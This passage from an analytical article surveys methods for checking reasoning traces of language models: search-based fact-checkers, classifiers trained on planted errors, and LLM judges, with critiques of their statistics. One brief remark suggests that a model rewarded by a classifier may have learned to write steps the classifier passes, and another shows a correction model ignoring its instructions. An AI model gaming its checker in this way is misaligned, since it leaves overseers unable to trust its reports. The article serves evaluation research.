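*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a system that helps a person inspect one long trace. It splits the trace into sentences and sets aside those with nothing to check, such as "Let us consider this approach". It sends the rest to Loki, an open-source fact-checking tool that turns each sentence into search queries and sorts the results into supporting, refuting and irrelevant evidence. If the sources conflict, or if there are none, ReasonDiag flags the sentence as a factual error. A separate component tests inferences with a logic solver, so the system might also catch the 46 in the Curie example.

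The researchers tested ReasonDiag on 13 traces from DeltaBench, a set of long traces that He and colleagues annotated section by section. Ten annotators labeled the 1,171 checkable sentences individually and counted mistakes that the model later corrected. Both ReasonDiag and the simpler methods they compared it with used GPT-5.

| Method | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
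| ReasonDiag | 0.306 | 0.801 | 0.386 |
| GPT-5 asked for a yes-or-no verdict on each sentence | 0.432 | 0.658 | 0.470 |
| GPT-5 with DeltaBench's instructions, adapted to sentences | 0.051 | 0.041 | 0.044 |

These are averages over the 13 traces. ReasonDiag found about four in five errors, more than either alternative, but roughly seven in ten of its flags were false alarms. Its F1 was lower than that of GPT-5 with a plain yes-or-no prompt, which used no search. The scores combine factual and logical errors, so they don't show how accurate the search component is on its own. The test was also small, and precision on individual traces ranged from 0.05 to 0.79.

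Some of the false alarms started with a search that returned the wrong claim. One trace stated, correctly, that any sum of consecutive integers is a difference of two triangular numbers. For example, 4 + 5 + 6 is 15, which is 21 minus 6. (A triangular number is a sum that counts up from 1, such as 1 + 2 + 3.) The search returned a related claim that was not equivalent, and the verifier treated it as a refutation. ReasonDiag then flagged steps that depended on the statement, and the researchers traced a run of 18 flagged steps back to this mistake. Flags that followed from an earlier mistake in this way made up 44% of ReasonDiag's false alarms.

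Chen and colleagues accept the low precision because a missed error leaves the user to search the whole trace, while a false alarm only requires a quick look at the evidence. This is sensible when a person reviews every flag, but it would make the flags a poor measure of error rates, since most of the flagged sentences are correct.

### Correcting the trace as the model writes it

*CheckRLM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks claims before the trace is complete. The system pauses the reasoning model after each paragraph, and a second model extracts the factual claims that would help answer the question. The system then searches a fixed collection for each claim and for the question itself, retrieving the three most relevant documents each time. The second model compares the paragraph with these documents and corrects any errors, changing as few words as possible. The reasoning model continues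 from the corrected text, so a false premise is less likely to cause errors in later steps.

In their worked example, the question was when the director of the film *Slap Her... She's French* was born. On its own, the reasoning model, QwQ-32B, named the wrong director, Jim Abrahams, and gave his supposed date of birth. With checking, the system corrected the director to Melanie Mayron after the first paragraph and then changed her date of birth from 21 July 1968 to the correct date, 20 October 1952.

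Xu and colleagues judged accuracy only by the final answers, and they do not report how many false claims the system caught or how many true ones it changed. They also measured running time and text length, and had GPT-4o record how early the corrections supplied the facts needed for the answer. The questions came from SimpleQA and from 2WikiMultiHopQA, which requires facts from several Wikipedia pages. The F1 scores below measure how closely the words of an answer match the reference, so they are not comparable with the detection scores above.

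| Method | 2WikiMultiHopQA | SimpleQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QwQ-32B without documents | 34.6 | 10.5 |
| One search before reasoning | 46.4 | 31.4 |
| Search-o1, in which the model searches as it reasons | 71.4 | 35.4 |
| Claims checked after the trace is complete | 60.2 | 38.3 |
| Claims checked after each paragraph (CheckRLM) | 73.4 | 40.0 |

Checking during the reasoning clearly beats checking afterwards on the multi-page questions. However, Search-o1 comes within two points of CheckRLM on these questions without checking any claims, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from access to the documents. The worked example also suggests this. The paragraph only speculated that the director was "someone like David Zucker", and the correction model added Mayron's name despite instructions never to add supplementary information. A better final answer is therefore weak evidence that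 the system recognizes false claims well.

CheckRLM would also be poor at counting errors, because it extracts only claims that help answer the question. It could leave the false chemistry claim unchecked, since that claim has no bearing on Curie's age. This hardly matters for a system meant to produce right answers.

### When the search finds no evidence

Suppose a checker extracts 100 claims from a set of traces. It confirms 75, refutes 10 and cannot verify the other 15. The error rate depends on what happens to those 15:

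| Treatment of the 15 claims | Calculation | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counted as false | 25 of 100 | 25% |
| Left out | 10 of 85 | 12% |
| Counted as true | 10 of 100 | 10% |

ReasonDiag follows the first rule. CheckRLM in effect follows the last, because it leaves a paragraph unchanged when the documents contain nothing relevant. Xu and colleagues had a practical reason to keep failed searches out of the trace. In a variant that added a summary of the documents, the correction model tended to write that the documents provided no useful information. The reasoning model could then conclude that the question was unanswerable and stop trying to answer it.

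In the Gemini audit, Gekhman and colleagues instructed the verifier to call a claim incorrect if it failed to find evidence, and to abstain only if the claim was unclear or the evidence inconclusive. Their description of the verifier suggests a broader rule, that it could abstain when it could not reliably determine whether a claim was correct. Under the actual instructions, a true statement about an obscure musician could make a trace count as "hallucinated" just because the search found no page about it. All ten "incorrect" labels in the hand check were right, so this may have been uncommon, but ten labels are too few to establish that.

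The true error rate usually lies between the extremes. Nearly half of the unsupported steps that Jacovi and colleagues checked by hand were false. If the same proportion held here, about 7 of the 15 unverified claims would be false and the true error rate would be 17%, which none of the three rules produces. That proportion came from much older models and from a search limited to three paragraphs per step, so using it as a general correction would be unwise.

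Comparisons between models can go wrong for the same reason. For example, two models might each make 10 refuted claims in 100, one writing about famous scientists and the other about minor local politicians. If the checker leaves another 5 claims unresolved for the first model and 25 for the second, counting those as false gives error rates of 15% and 35%. The difference comes from what the web covers and isn't reliable evidence of which model is more accurate. Publishing the number of confirmed, refuted and unresolved claims avoids this problem, because readers can then apply whichever rule suits their purpose. Several of the 16 people who tried ReasonDiag similarly asked for it to separate missing evidence from contradicting evidence.

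### What extraction can distort

Extracting a claim from the trace can change its meaning. Suppose the extractor shortens the second step in the Curie example to "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in chemistry". The verifier would rightly accept this, because she won the chemistry prize in 1911. But the original step made a false statement about her *first* prize, and the verifier would miss the error because the extractor dropped that word.

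An extractor has to limit how much surrounding context it adds to each claim, because adding all of it would make the claims long and hard to search for. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes treating missing context as a problem only if including it would change the verdict. By that test, leaving "first" out of the chemistry claim is a serious fault, but leaving the city out of "The 1911 Nobel Prize ceremony was on 10 December" is not. However, a fact-checker can't be sure whether an omission matters without checking the fuller claim too.

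The way an extractor divides sentences also affects the count. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 32.9, depending on the extraction method. One of its own examples is a sentence about a woman who won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. An extractor can treat the sentence as one claim or divide it into three, covering the medal, the event and the date. If only the date is wrong, the sentence's error rate is 100% when it counts as one claim and 33% when it counts as three. In the Curie trace, keeping the year and field of the first prize together would give one false claim in four instead of one in five.

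Much of the text in a trace is also tentative, which is rarely a problem in biographies. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating every statement as checkable can unfairly penalize a model for examples and hypotheticals. A proof by contradiction, for instance, begins by assuming something false. If an extractor turns "Suppose the square root of 2 is a fraction" into "The square root of 2 is a fraction", it introduces an error that the model did not make.

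Guesses are harder to classify. In the film example, QwQ-32B wrote that it thought Mayron was born on 21 July 1968, but that it should double-check and might be mixing her up with someone else. CheckRLM's extractor reduced this to "Melanie Mayron was born on July 21, 1968." Dropping the uncertainty is harmless when correcting the trace, and arguably desirable, since the date was wrong and the model might have gone on to use it. In an error count, though, the extracted sentence would look the same as a false claim the model had made confidently.

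Ignoring every hedged statement is also unsafe, because a guess can later become an assertion. One participant in the study by Chen and colleagues found this in a DeepSeek-R1 answer about baseball statistics from 1977. The model first hedged its figures with phrases such as "I recall" and "but I'm not sure", then restated them as facts without new evidence. An extractor would need to record the hedge on the first mention and still check the restatement.

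Extractors should also record claims that the model retracts, at least when developers use the traces for training. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six open models with rewards for correct final answers. The models became more likely to select false facts from their own rewarded traces in multiple-choice questions, and the increase was almost the same whether or not the model had retracted the false fact in the trace. An extractor that drops retracted claims without recording them would hide these errors from developers.

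### What the search and the verifier can miss

A search can only return evidence about what the query mentions, and here the query comes from the claim being checked. When Xu and colleagues checked the film trace only after it was complete, the extracted claims were that Jim Abrahams directed the film and that Abrahams was born on 16 July 1940. The search results showed that Mayron was the director, but none of the documents gave Mayron's date of birth, since no query had mentioned Mayron. The corrected trace listed the date as unavailable, and the model answered "1965". When the system instead checked each paragraph in turn, it had Mayron's name by the second search and found the correct date in the same collection.

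Even when a search returns a relevant page, the verifier can misread it. Rao and Callison-Burch found that their 1-billion-parameter verifier's most common mistake on general claims was accepting an unsupported claim because it shared words with the document. On scientific claims, the most common mistake was excessive caution, which accounted for 41% of its errors. For example, it rejected a true claim about the 1,000 Genomes Project because the document did not mention the number of genomes. A larger verifier would probably make fewer mistakes of both kinds. But the two kinds push the measured error rate in opposite directions, so the overall rate can be plausible even when individual verdicts are wrong.

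Limiting searches to reduce cost can also leave errors undetected. If each trace in the Gemini audit had contained five facts, checking all 200,000 traces would have required a million search-enabled calls. For general-knowledge questions, Atmakuru and Goyal reduced the cost by using GPT-4.1-mini to pick out three suspicious claims per trace and searching only for those. They needed just one confirmed falsehood from each trace, so missing others did not matter. Anyone who used this method to measure an error rate would miss every falsehood that the model did not flag as suspicious.

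A verifier with search can have a milder form of the same problem. Gemini-2.5-Flash both wrote the traces in the audit and judged the claims in them. Search results should correct any falsehood it learned in training, but only if it relies on them. When the results are thin or ambiguous, it may rely on its training instead and accept the claim. Gekhman and colleagues did not measure how often this happened. They could have asked the verifier to judge a set of known falsehoods with search off, then turned search on and counted how many of the accepted ones it still accepted.

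Using a verifier from another developer would remove some of these shared errors, but not all, because different models learn from many of the same web pages, and the search engine returns those pages too. If enough websites wrongly gave chemistry as the field of Curie's 1903 prize, one model might repeat the error in a trace, the verifier might rate it as plausible, and the search results would appear to confirm it.

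## Classifiers trained on planted errors

Searching the web for every claim in a long trace takes time and money. A trained classifier is cheaper to run because it labels text true or false without looking anything up. But it has to learn from thousands of examples already labeled true or false. If 7% of a model's steps were false, annotators would need to read about 1,400 steps to find 100 false ones. REVEAL required 5 to 10 minutes of annotation per step, so at that rate the work would take one person roughly 120 to 240 hours.

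To train a classifier, researchers often take reasoning traces they believe to be correct and insert errors themselves. They know what they changed, so every planted error comes with a label, and they can make as many as they like. But the classifier may learn to detect planted errors and do much worse on the ones models make on their own.

### How to plant an error

The simplest method replaces a name or date with another of the same type. Jiao, Zhang and Li (2025), in *Trustworthy Reasoning*, used software to find named entities and sort them into 18 types, such as people, dates and organizations, then replaced entities at random. In their example, the American actor Gene Wilder replaces the English poet Adelaide Anne Procter, so the passage describes Wilder as a poet who lived from 1825 to 1864.

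Researchers can plant an error in a calculation by altering a number. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) studied the mistakes that small models made in long multiplication, then wrote a program to imitate them. The program adds or drops a carry, changes one or two digits, or shifts the result by a small amount.

Invalid inferences are harder to plant with a program, but a language model can write them. Li, Luo and Du (2024), in *FG-PRM*, gave Llama-3-70B a mathematics problem and the first steps of a correct solution, and told it to write the next step with a chosen kind of mistake. The model first checked that the step suited that kind of mistake, since a bare calculation has no place for a false fact about the world. But when Wu and colleagues prompted language models to plant errors, the models often wrote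 that they were making a mistake, or made one that looked unnatural.

Entity swaps can also produce wrong labels. "Marie Curie lived in France" might become "Marie Curie lived in Poland", which is also true, but the method would label it false. Swaps also change only the words that the software recognizes as entities. In the Curie trace, "chemistry" is an ordinary noun, so the software would probably skip it, and the training data would contain few errors like the one in step 2. That error is also plausible in context, because Curie did win a chemistry prize, while a random swap is often absurd.

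### The RELIANCE classifier

Jiao and colleagues built their classifier as part of RELIANCE, a system they published in July 2025. They had DeepSeek-R1 turn about 6,000 samples from Wikipedia entries into questions with step-by-step reasoning. They labeled these originals correct and describe no check for mistakes DeepSeek-R1 might have introduced. They then swapped entities to make more than five altered copies of each original, which brought the total to 38,539 training samples.

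They then fine-tuned five small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, to read a question and its reasoning and answer "True" or "False". Before this training, the same models were close to guessing. With two different prompts, their balanced accuracy ranged from 0.48 to 0.59. After it, the best of them, Llama-3.2-3B, labeled 97.2% of 1,000 test samples correctly:

| Test samples | Classifier answered "True" | Classifier answered "False" |
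| --- | --- | --- |
| 131 correct | 116 | 15 |
| 869 altered | 13 | 856 |

Because most of the samples were altered, a classifier that always answered "False" would have been right 86.9% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would have been only 0.5. Llama-3.2-3B reached a balanced accuracy of 0.935. It caught 98.5% of the altered samples but also rejected 11.5% of the correct ones. Such false alarms matter more in real traces, where most steps are usually true.

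The test may also have been easier than it looks. Jiao and colleagues report no overlap between the test and training samples, but they do not say whether they kept all versions of each original passage on the same side of the split. If they didn't, the classifier could have learned many of a test passage's facts from other altered copies in the training data, since each copy would have left most of those facts intact.

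### What it reported about reasoning models

Jiao and colleagues used a classifier of this kind to score ten reasoning models, which newer models have since overtaken. They split each trace at blank lines and at the words "First", "Next", "Finally" and "Wait". The classifier labelled each piece separately, with the question as context, and a model's score was the share of pieces labelled true. OpenAI's o1 scored 82.57% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 81.93%. Taken literally, these scores would mean that more than one piece in six was false.

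We have several reasons to doubt that reading. The classifier was trained on whole chains of reasoning, where a swapped name can clash with the rest of the text. A single step offers fewer such clues. Some pieces of a trace make no factual claim ("Wait, let me read the question again"), but the classifier has to answer "True" or "False" anyway. We can't tell how it handles such pieces from its accuracy on whole chains.

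The ranking is also odd. A version of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters scored 73.66%, while QwQ-32B, a model 64 times its size, scored 66.01%. Jiao and colleagues credit the small model's reinforcement learning, and a version without it scored only 42.24%. But that training was in mathematics, and I would not expect it to teach such a small model enough facts about the world to gain 31 points.

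The training may instead have changed how the model wrote, for example by making it restate the question more and make fewer factual claims. The classifier may also reject more of QwQ's true steps because of their style. Either would distort the ranking even if the models were equally truthful.

The paper also does not give the source of the o1 text its classifier read. OpenAI hides o1's raw reasoning, and if the researchers used OpenAI's summaries instead, the 82.57% applies to the summaries and not to the trace.

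### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

When a classifier's error rates are known, simple algebra can correct the share it reports, as epidemiologists do with imperfect medical tests. Jiao and colleagues treat "factually correct" as the positive class, the reverse of the Curie example, so sensitivity (*Se*) is the share of correct steps that the classifier labels correct, and specificity (*Sp*) is the share of false steps that it labels false.

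Let *p* be the true share of correct steps and *m* the measured share. The steps that the classifier calls true include correct steps that it rightly passes and false steps that it misses:

m = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for *p* gives

p = (m + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

For the best classifier, *Se* is 116/131, or 0.885, and *Sp* is 856/869, or 0.985. In a flawless trace *p* is 1, so *m* equals *Se*, and the classifier would report that only about 89% of the steps were correct. For o1, the formula gives

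p = (0.8257 + 0.985 − 1) / (0.885 + 0.985 − 1) ≈ 0.93.

If the test error rates carried over to real steps, about 7% of o1's steps would be false, not 17%, and about three in five of the steps that the classifier flagged would be correct. The same calculation raises the other scores:

| Model | Measured share correct | Corrected share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 83.00% | 94% |
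| o1 | 82.57% | 93% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 81.93% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-671B | 76.85% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, with mathematics training | 73.66% | 83% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.01% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, without it | 42.24% | 47% |

The order stays the same because the formula applies the same error rates to every model. If the classifier flags QwQ's writing more readily than the small model's, the formula needs separate error rates for each model.

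The corrected figures are also less precise than they look. The test had only 131 correct samples, so the classifier's sensitivity could plausibly be from 82% to 93%. That range alone means o1's corrected share could be from 89% to 100%.

A further problem is that Jiao and colleagues never say which of their five classifiers produced the scores. The choice makes a large difference:

| Classifier | Correct samples passed | Altered samples caught | o1's corrected share |
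| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.5% | 98.5% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.5% | 97.7% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78.8% | 97.5% | 105% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.6% | 97.4% | 105% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 69.7% | 96.8% | 119% |

A share cannot exceed 100%. Sampling error could explain the two results of 105%, but probably not the 119%. If the researchers used the smallest classifier, its error rates in testing cannot apply to o1's steps.

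Even with the best classifier, the formula gives one impossible result, a corrected share of 104%. It comes from one of several models that Jiao and colleagues later trained with the classifier's approval as part of the reward. That model scored 92.10%, above the 88.5% expected for a flawless trace. The classifier's sensitivity might be near 93%, the top of the plausible range, which would make o1's corrected share about 89%. Or the model may have learned to write steps that the classifier passes more readily than ordinary true text.

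### A separate detector for each kind of error

RELIANCE's classifier gives the same verdict for every kind of mistake. Li and colleagues had earlier trained six detectors, one for each kind of error, on 12,000 examples made from mathematics problems. The table compares the detectors' results on planted errors with those of GPT-3.5, which received instructions but no special training.

| Planted error | Example | FG-PRM precision / recall | GPT-3.5 precision / recall |
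| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contradicts the question | The user gave away 2 apples, and the model writes 3 | 0.43 / 0.57 | 0.40 / 0.44 |
| Contradicts an earlier step | A week has 7 days, so multiply 24 hours by 6 | 0.51 / 0.60 | 0.49 / 0.60 |
| Ignores an instruction | Gives 0.25 when the user wanted a fraction | 0.53 / 0.56 | 0.45 / 0.46 |
| Calculation error | 2 × (4 + 3) = 16 | 0.41 / 0.55 | 0.42 / 0.54 |
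| False fact | The capital of Australia is Sydney | 0.40 / 0.46 | 0.41 / 0.48 |
| Fabrication | The population of Atlantis is 1.2 million | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.89 / 0.92 |

These results are weak, given that the detectors had trained on errors from the same source. About half of their flags were wrong. They clearly outperformed GPT-3.5 only on ignored instructions and contradictions of the question, and they did far worse than it on fabrications.

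The fabrications were probably too easy to spot. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, found 99% of them with a precision of 0.95, but only a third of the calculation errors. The instructions to Llama-3-70B included examples of fabrications such as "Dr. Eleanor Rigby's groundbreaking work on temporal physics", which would stand out in a solution to a math problem. A high score on errors like these is weak evidence that a detector can find a false date in a plausible sentence.

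Li and colleagues also tried a single classifier that chose among the six errors and "no error". Its average F1 was 0.450, compared with 0.499 for the separate detectors. It tended to predict "no error" because most steps in its training data were sound. RELIANCE's classifier, by contrast, was trained mostly on altered samples, which may help explain why it rejected so many correct ones.

### From planted errors to natural ones

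Li and colleagues did test their detectors on natural errors. Annotators labeled ChatGPT's solutions and collected 50 for each kind of error. The detectors again outperformed the prompted models on contradictions of the question and of earlier steps, and again did worse on false facts and fabrications. Li and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the detectors' small size and limited knowledge of the world. Every solution in each set of 50 contained that kind of error, so the test could not measure false alarms on error-free solutions.

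The detectors also chose among 64 solutions that Llama-3-70B had written for each problem. On the MATH benchmark, the chosen solution had the right answer 58% of the time, compared with 53% for a process reward model trained on human labels and 48% for taking the most common answer. Any mistakes in those solutions were natural rather than planted, so some of what the detectors had learned transferred to natural errors. But this test measured only whether the final answer was right, not whether the steps were true.

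Wu and colleagues compared planted and natural errors more directly, and found a much larger gap. They trained three small models, of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. One-fifth of the training solutions contained planted errors, each followed by the line "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The researchers trained the models to write the admission and the correction, but not the error.

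In the test, the model continued a solution that had been cut off immediately after its first error. Some of the errors were planted, and others were made naturally by a copy of the same model trained only on correct solutions. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognized 94% of the planted errors but only 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, gemma-3 recognized 83% of the planted errors and 20% of the natural ones. Recognition was drastically lower for natural errors in every case except Qwen2.5 on multiplication, where it fell from 100% to 78%.

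Wu and colleagues tested whether the planted errors in multiplication resembled the natural ones. They took 100 natural errors from each model and ran their program 10,000 times at the point where each had occurred. The program reproduced at least 95% of them digit for digit. The wrong numbers were therefore familiar from training, and the researchers conclude that the difference lay in the context. The program plants errors at random points, often where the model would have got the step right, whereas natural errors occur where the model tends to go wrong and is therefore also more likely to accept them.

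This experiment used small models on toy tasks, and each model was in effect checking its own kind of mistake. A separate classifier would not necessarily miss the same mistakes. But RELIANCE's classifier has at most 7 billion parameters and no access to search results, so it must judge each step from memory. The facts that o1 gets wrong are likely to be obscure ones that a much smaller model is unlikely to know, whereas recognizing that Gene Wilder was not a Victorian poet takes far less knowledge.

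Some evidence suggests that detectors can generalize across kinds of error. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) describes detectors that use a model's internal activity instead of its text. After training only on reasoning errors, they could also distinguish a true statement from slightly edited false versions of it. But the edited statements were only in the test data, so the result doesn't show that a detector trained on planted errors can find natural ones.

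Poor transfer to natural errors would change RELIANCE's corrected scores considerably. If the classifier still passed 88.5% of true steps but caught only half of the natural false ones, instead of 98.5%, o1's corrected share of true steps would be 84%, not 93%. If it caught half of the false steps and passed 95% of the true ones, the share would be 72%. Jiao and colleagues report no test on natural errors that would rule out these rates. They could test for this by having people label a sample of steps from the same traces, including steps the classifier had passed, and measuring its error rates on that sample.

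## Language models as judges of a trace

RELIANCE's small classifier was trained on planted errors. A large general-purpose model can look for errors without that training. Researchers give it a trace and a description of what counts as an error, and ask it what is wrong. A model used this way is called a judge. Judges draw on far more knowledge than small classifiers and can describe any kind of error in plain words, but their results vary widely. When eight judges were given the same 237 solutions, one flagged 23% as containing an error and another flagged 95%.

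### Prompting a judge

That figure comes from the physics test by Yeadon and colleagues, who gave each judge the question, a solution in numbered steps, and the definition of an error that their annotators used. The judge returned a yes-or-no answer on whether the solution contained an error, the number of the first false step, its confidence from 0 to 100 that there was an error, and a one-sentence reason. For the Curie trace, a good judge would return "yes", step 2, a high number, and a reason such as "her 1903 prize was in physics".

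A judge can read the whole trace at once or one step at a time. Only step-by-step reading makes it possible to stop a model before it finishes, but false alarms add up. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of true steps, an error-free trace of 12 steps has a 46% chance of at least one flag. The judge also misses evidence from later steps, and *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that a passage can look plausible until its consequences appear.

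A middle course is to show the judge the whole trace and ask for a verdict on every step. When Pandit and colleagues did this instead of asking only for the first error, GPT-5's F1 for finding the first error rose from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8, but GPT-4.1's fell from 21.3 to 11.9. They guess that labeling every step makes a model look more closely, which helps only if the model can tell good steps from bad. Longer reasoning also helped gpt-oss-120b, whose score for labeling steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6 when its reasoning effort was set to high instead of low.

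Judges can be less accurate at locating errors when they have to give more information in one reply. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) had judges look for planted errors in 30-step logs of AI agents. GPT-4.1 found the right step 58.8% of the time when it had to identify only the step, and 50.8% when it also had to name the responsible agent, choose among 17 types of error and give a reason. Claude Sonnet 5 dropped from 57.2% to 51.4%.

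Small differences in definition can matter even more. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a judge classified how a model dealt with a mistake planted in its reasoning. With four versions of its prompt, the judge agreed with the human consensus on 84%, 63%, 49% and 20% of cases. The researchers deliberately picked many cases where the versions produced different answers, so the spread on ordinary cases would be smaller. One likely cause of the differences was a clause about models that later used the right value without mentioning the mistake.

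Some prompts don't let the model answer that a trace has no errors. One in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tells a model that its earlier answer was wrong, that at least one step must therefore contain an error, and that it must choose exactly one step. This is reasonable for repairing a failed solution, but it can't be used to measure how often solutions contain errors.

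### Eight judges and 237 physics solutions

Yeadon and colleagues selected 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection written to be hard for the best models. Each question needed several steps of reasoning and had one exact answer. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question once, producing 237 solutions in which any errors are the models' own. The models wrote the solutions in numbered steps, as requested, so the text is shorter and tidier than a reasoning model's raw working. Solutions with errors typically had 10 to 13 steps.

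Physicists labeled 174 of the 237 solutions, and language models separately labeled all 237 through a structured debate. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed a label, GPT-5.5 argued against it, Claude replied, GPT-5.5 produced its own label, and Claude gave a final verdict after seeing everything. The lead author then settled the disagreements between the two groups without knowing which group had proposed which label, and consulted two newer models in the process.

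Among the solutions that both had labeled, the physicists and the models agreed on whether the final answer was correct for 95.6% and on whether there was an error for 79.3%. When both named a step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected by chance. By the final labels, 130 solutions had no errors, 83 reached a wrong answer, and the other 24 reached the right answer despite an error in the reasoning.

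These labels are decent but open to dispute. The lead author had to decide 42 of them, including 16 of the 24 in the last group, and GPT-5.5 helped label solutions it had written. A judge may therefore score below 1 partly because some labels are wrong.

Eight other judges, chosen to range from weak to very strong, then read each solution without the reference answer:

| Judge | Flag rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
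| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94.5% | 0.972 | 0.078 | 0.525 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64.6% | 0.676 | 0.380 | 0.528 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30.0% | 0.343 | 0.736 | 0.540 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.4% | 0.648 | 0.543 | 0.595 |
| Grok 4.3 | 28.3% | 0.426 | 0.837 | 0.632 |
| Kimi K3 | 23.2% | 0.389 | 0.899 | 0.644 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.7% | 0.769 | 0.822 | 0.795 |
| Fable 5 | 35.0% | 0.726 | 0.961 | 0.844 |

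The mean balanced accuracy was 0.637, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance, but the top two judges did much better than the rest. Fable 5, from Anthropic, caught nearly three-quarters of the faulty solutions and wrongly flagged only about 4% of the sound ones. Kimi K3 ran with little reasoning to save money, so its score is weak evidence of what the model can do. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest sensitivity because it flagged nearly everything. A stricter threshold would not help, since its confidence scores were no higher for faulty solutions than for sound ones.

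Finding the right step was much harder. On average, the judges both flagged a faulty solution and named the labeled step only 26.1% of the time. Debatable labels account for some of the misses. On the 19 solutions where the physicists, the model debate and the final standard all had the same step, the figure was 38.2%. These errors were probably also the most obvious ones, so even 38.2% may overstate how well the judges locate errors.

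### How the reference answer misleads the evaluator

Benchmarks include reference answers, so it seems natural to give them to the judge. Yeadon and colleagues varied how they presented the answer, while keeping the solutions and the definition of an error the same. In one condition, they showed the judge the correct answer but said it was unverified. In another, they said the answer was known to be correct and warned that a solution can reach the right answer through a false step. In a third, the judge gave a verdict without the answer, then saw the answer and could revise the verdict.

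| What the judge saw | Balanced accuracy | Exact localization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One step at a time, no reference answer | 0.614 | 0.196 |
| Whole solution, no reference answer | 0.637 | 0.261 |
| Whole solution, answer marked as unverified | 0.712 | 0.291 |
| Whole solution, answer marked as correct | 0.796 | 0.379 |
| Own verdict first, then the correct answer | 0.783 | 0.418 |

The rise from 0.637 to 0.796 is weak evidence that the judges got better at checking reasoning, because nearly all of the gain in catching errors came from solutions with a wrong answer. Sensitivity on those solutions rose from about 0.65 to about 0.95. A judge can detect that they contain an error without understanding the physics, by comparing the final answer with the reference. If the solution concludes 12 and the reference is 15, there must be a mistake somewhere. Qwen3-32B, which was close to guessing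 without the reference answer, caught 96% of these solutions with it, compared with 99% for Fable 5.

In 24 solutions, the final answer is correct but a step is false, so the reference answer does not reveal the error. Mean sensitivity on these solutions fell from 0.52 to 0.44. Six of the eight judges got worse, one stayed the same and one improved slightly. With so few solutions, the fall could be due to chance (the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.196 to +0.030), but the results show no sign of the improvement that the overall score suggests.

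A high balanced accuracy doesn't by itself show that a judge can check reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary judge that never reads the reasoning and flags a solution only if its answer differs from the reference. It would catch all 83 solutions with wrong answers, miss all 24 flawed solutions with correct answers, and raise no false alarms. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.888, higher than Fable 5's score without the reference answer.

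In most of the 24 missed cases, the error did not affect the result. Eight errors were in a line of reasoning that the model later repaired or abandoned, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that happened not to change the answer. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their conclusion. In one, the question asked, among other things, whether fitting a mute to a violin bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model answered "lowers" because the *amplitude* falls. That is the wrong quantity, but the frequency also falls, so the answer was correct. Someone who only wants right answers can ignore most of these errors, but someone counting false statements has to find them without help from the reference answer.

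Seeing the correct answer improved localization to 0.379. Judges missed fewer faulty solutions, but they flagged a step *after* the true first error in 35% of faulty solutions, up from 21%. They may have worked backwards from the wrong conclusion and stopped at the first problem they found, but the experiment can't confirm this. Judges may also tend to flag errors late in general. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, where the judges saw no correct answers, 87 of GPT-4.1's 128 wrong guesses fell after the planted error, as did 105 of Claude Sonnet 5's 133.

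### Swapping in a false reference answer

Solutions with right answers differ from those with wrong answers in other ways too, so comparing them can't prove that the judges relied on the reference answer. Yeadon and colleagues therefore tested this directly with seven of the judges, leaving out Kimi K3. They kept each solution unchanged and altered only the answer that the prompt presented as known to be correct.

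In the first version, judges received 82 solutions with wrong answers and were told that each solution's own wrong answer was the correct one. The share of these solutions they flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true reference answer and 39 points lower than with no reference. The strong judges were affected too. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84% of the solutions without a reference answer and 27% with the false one, and Fable 5 went from 83% to 19%.

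The false reference even led judges to miss errors they had already found. In 177 cases, a judge working without a reference had identified the exact step with the error. It judged the solution correct in only 2 of those cases when given the true reference, but in 98 when given the false one.

In the second version, the researchers did the reverse, taking 50 error-free solutions and giving the judge a wrong reference answer that another model had produced for the same question. Flags rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the judge blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning that was correct according to the final labels, when it could fairly have reported only that the conclusion disagreed with the reference. Similarly, if a misprint gave Curie's age as 46, a judge of the Curie trace that trusted the misprint might accept "1911 minus 1867 is 46" and object to the correction.

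The judges had some reason to behave this way, because the prompt had told them that the answer was correct, and agreement with a correct answer is evidence that the reasoning is sound. But that evidence comes from outside the trace, and a judge that uses it isn't checking the reasoning itself, as the evaluator assumes. The experiment shows that a specific complaint about a specific step can come from the reference answer and not from the step. It doesn't measure how often judges go wrong when the references are reliable.

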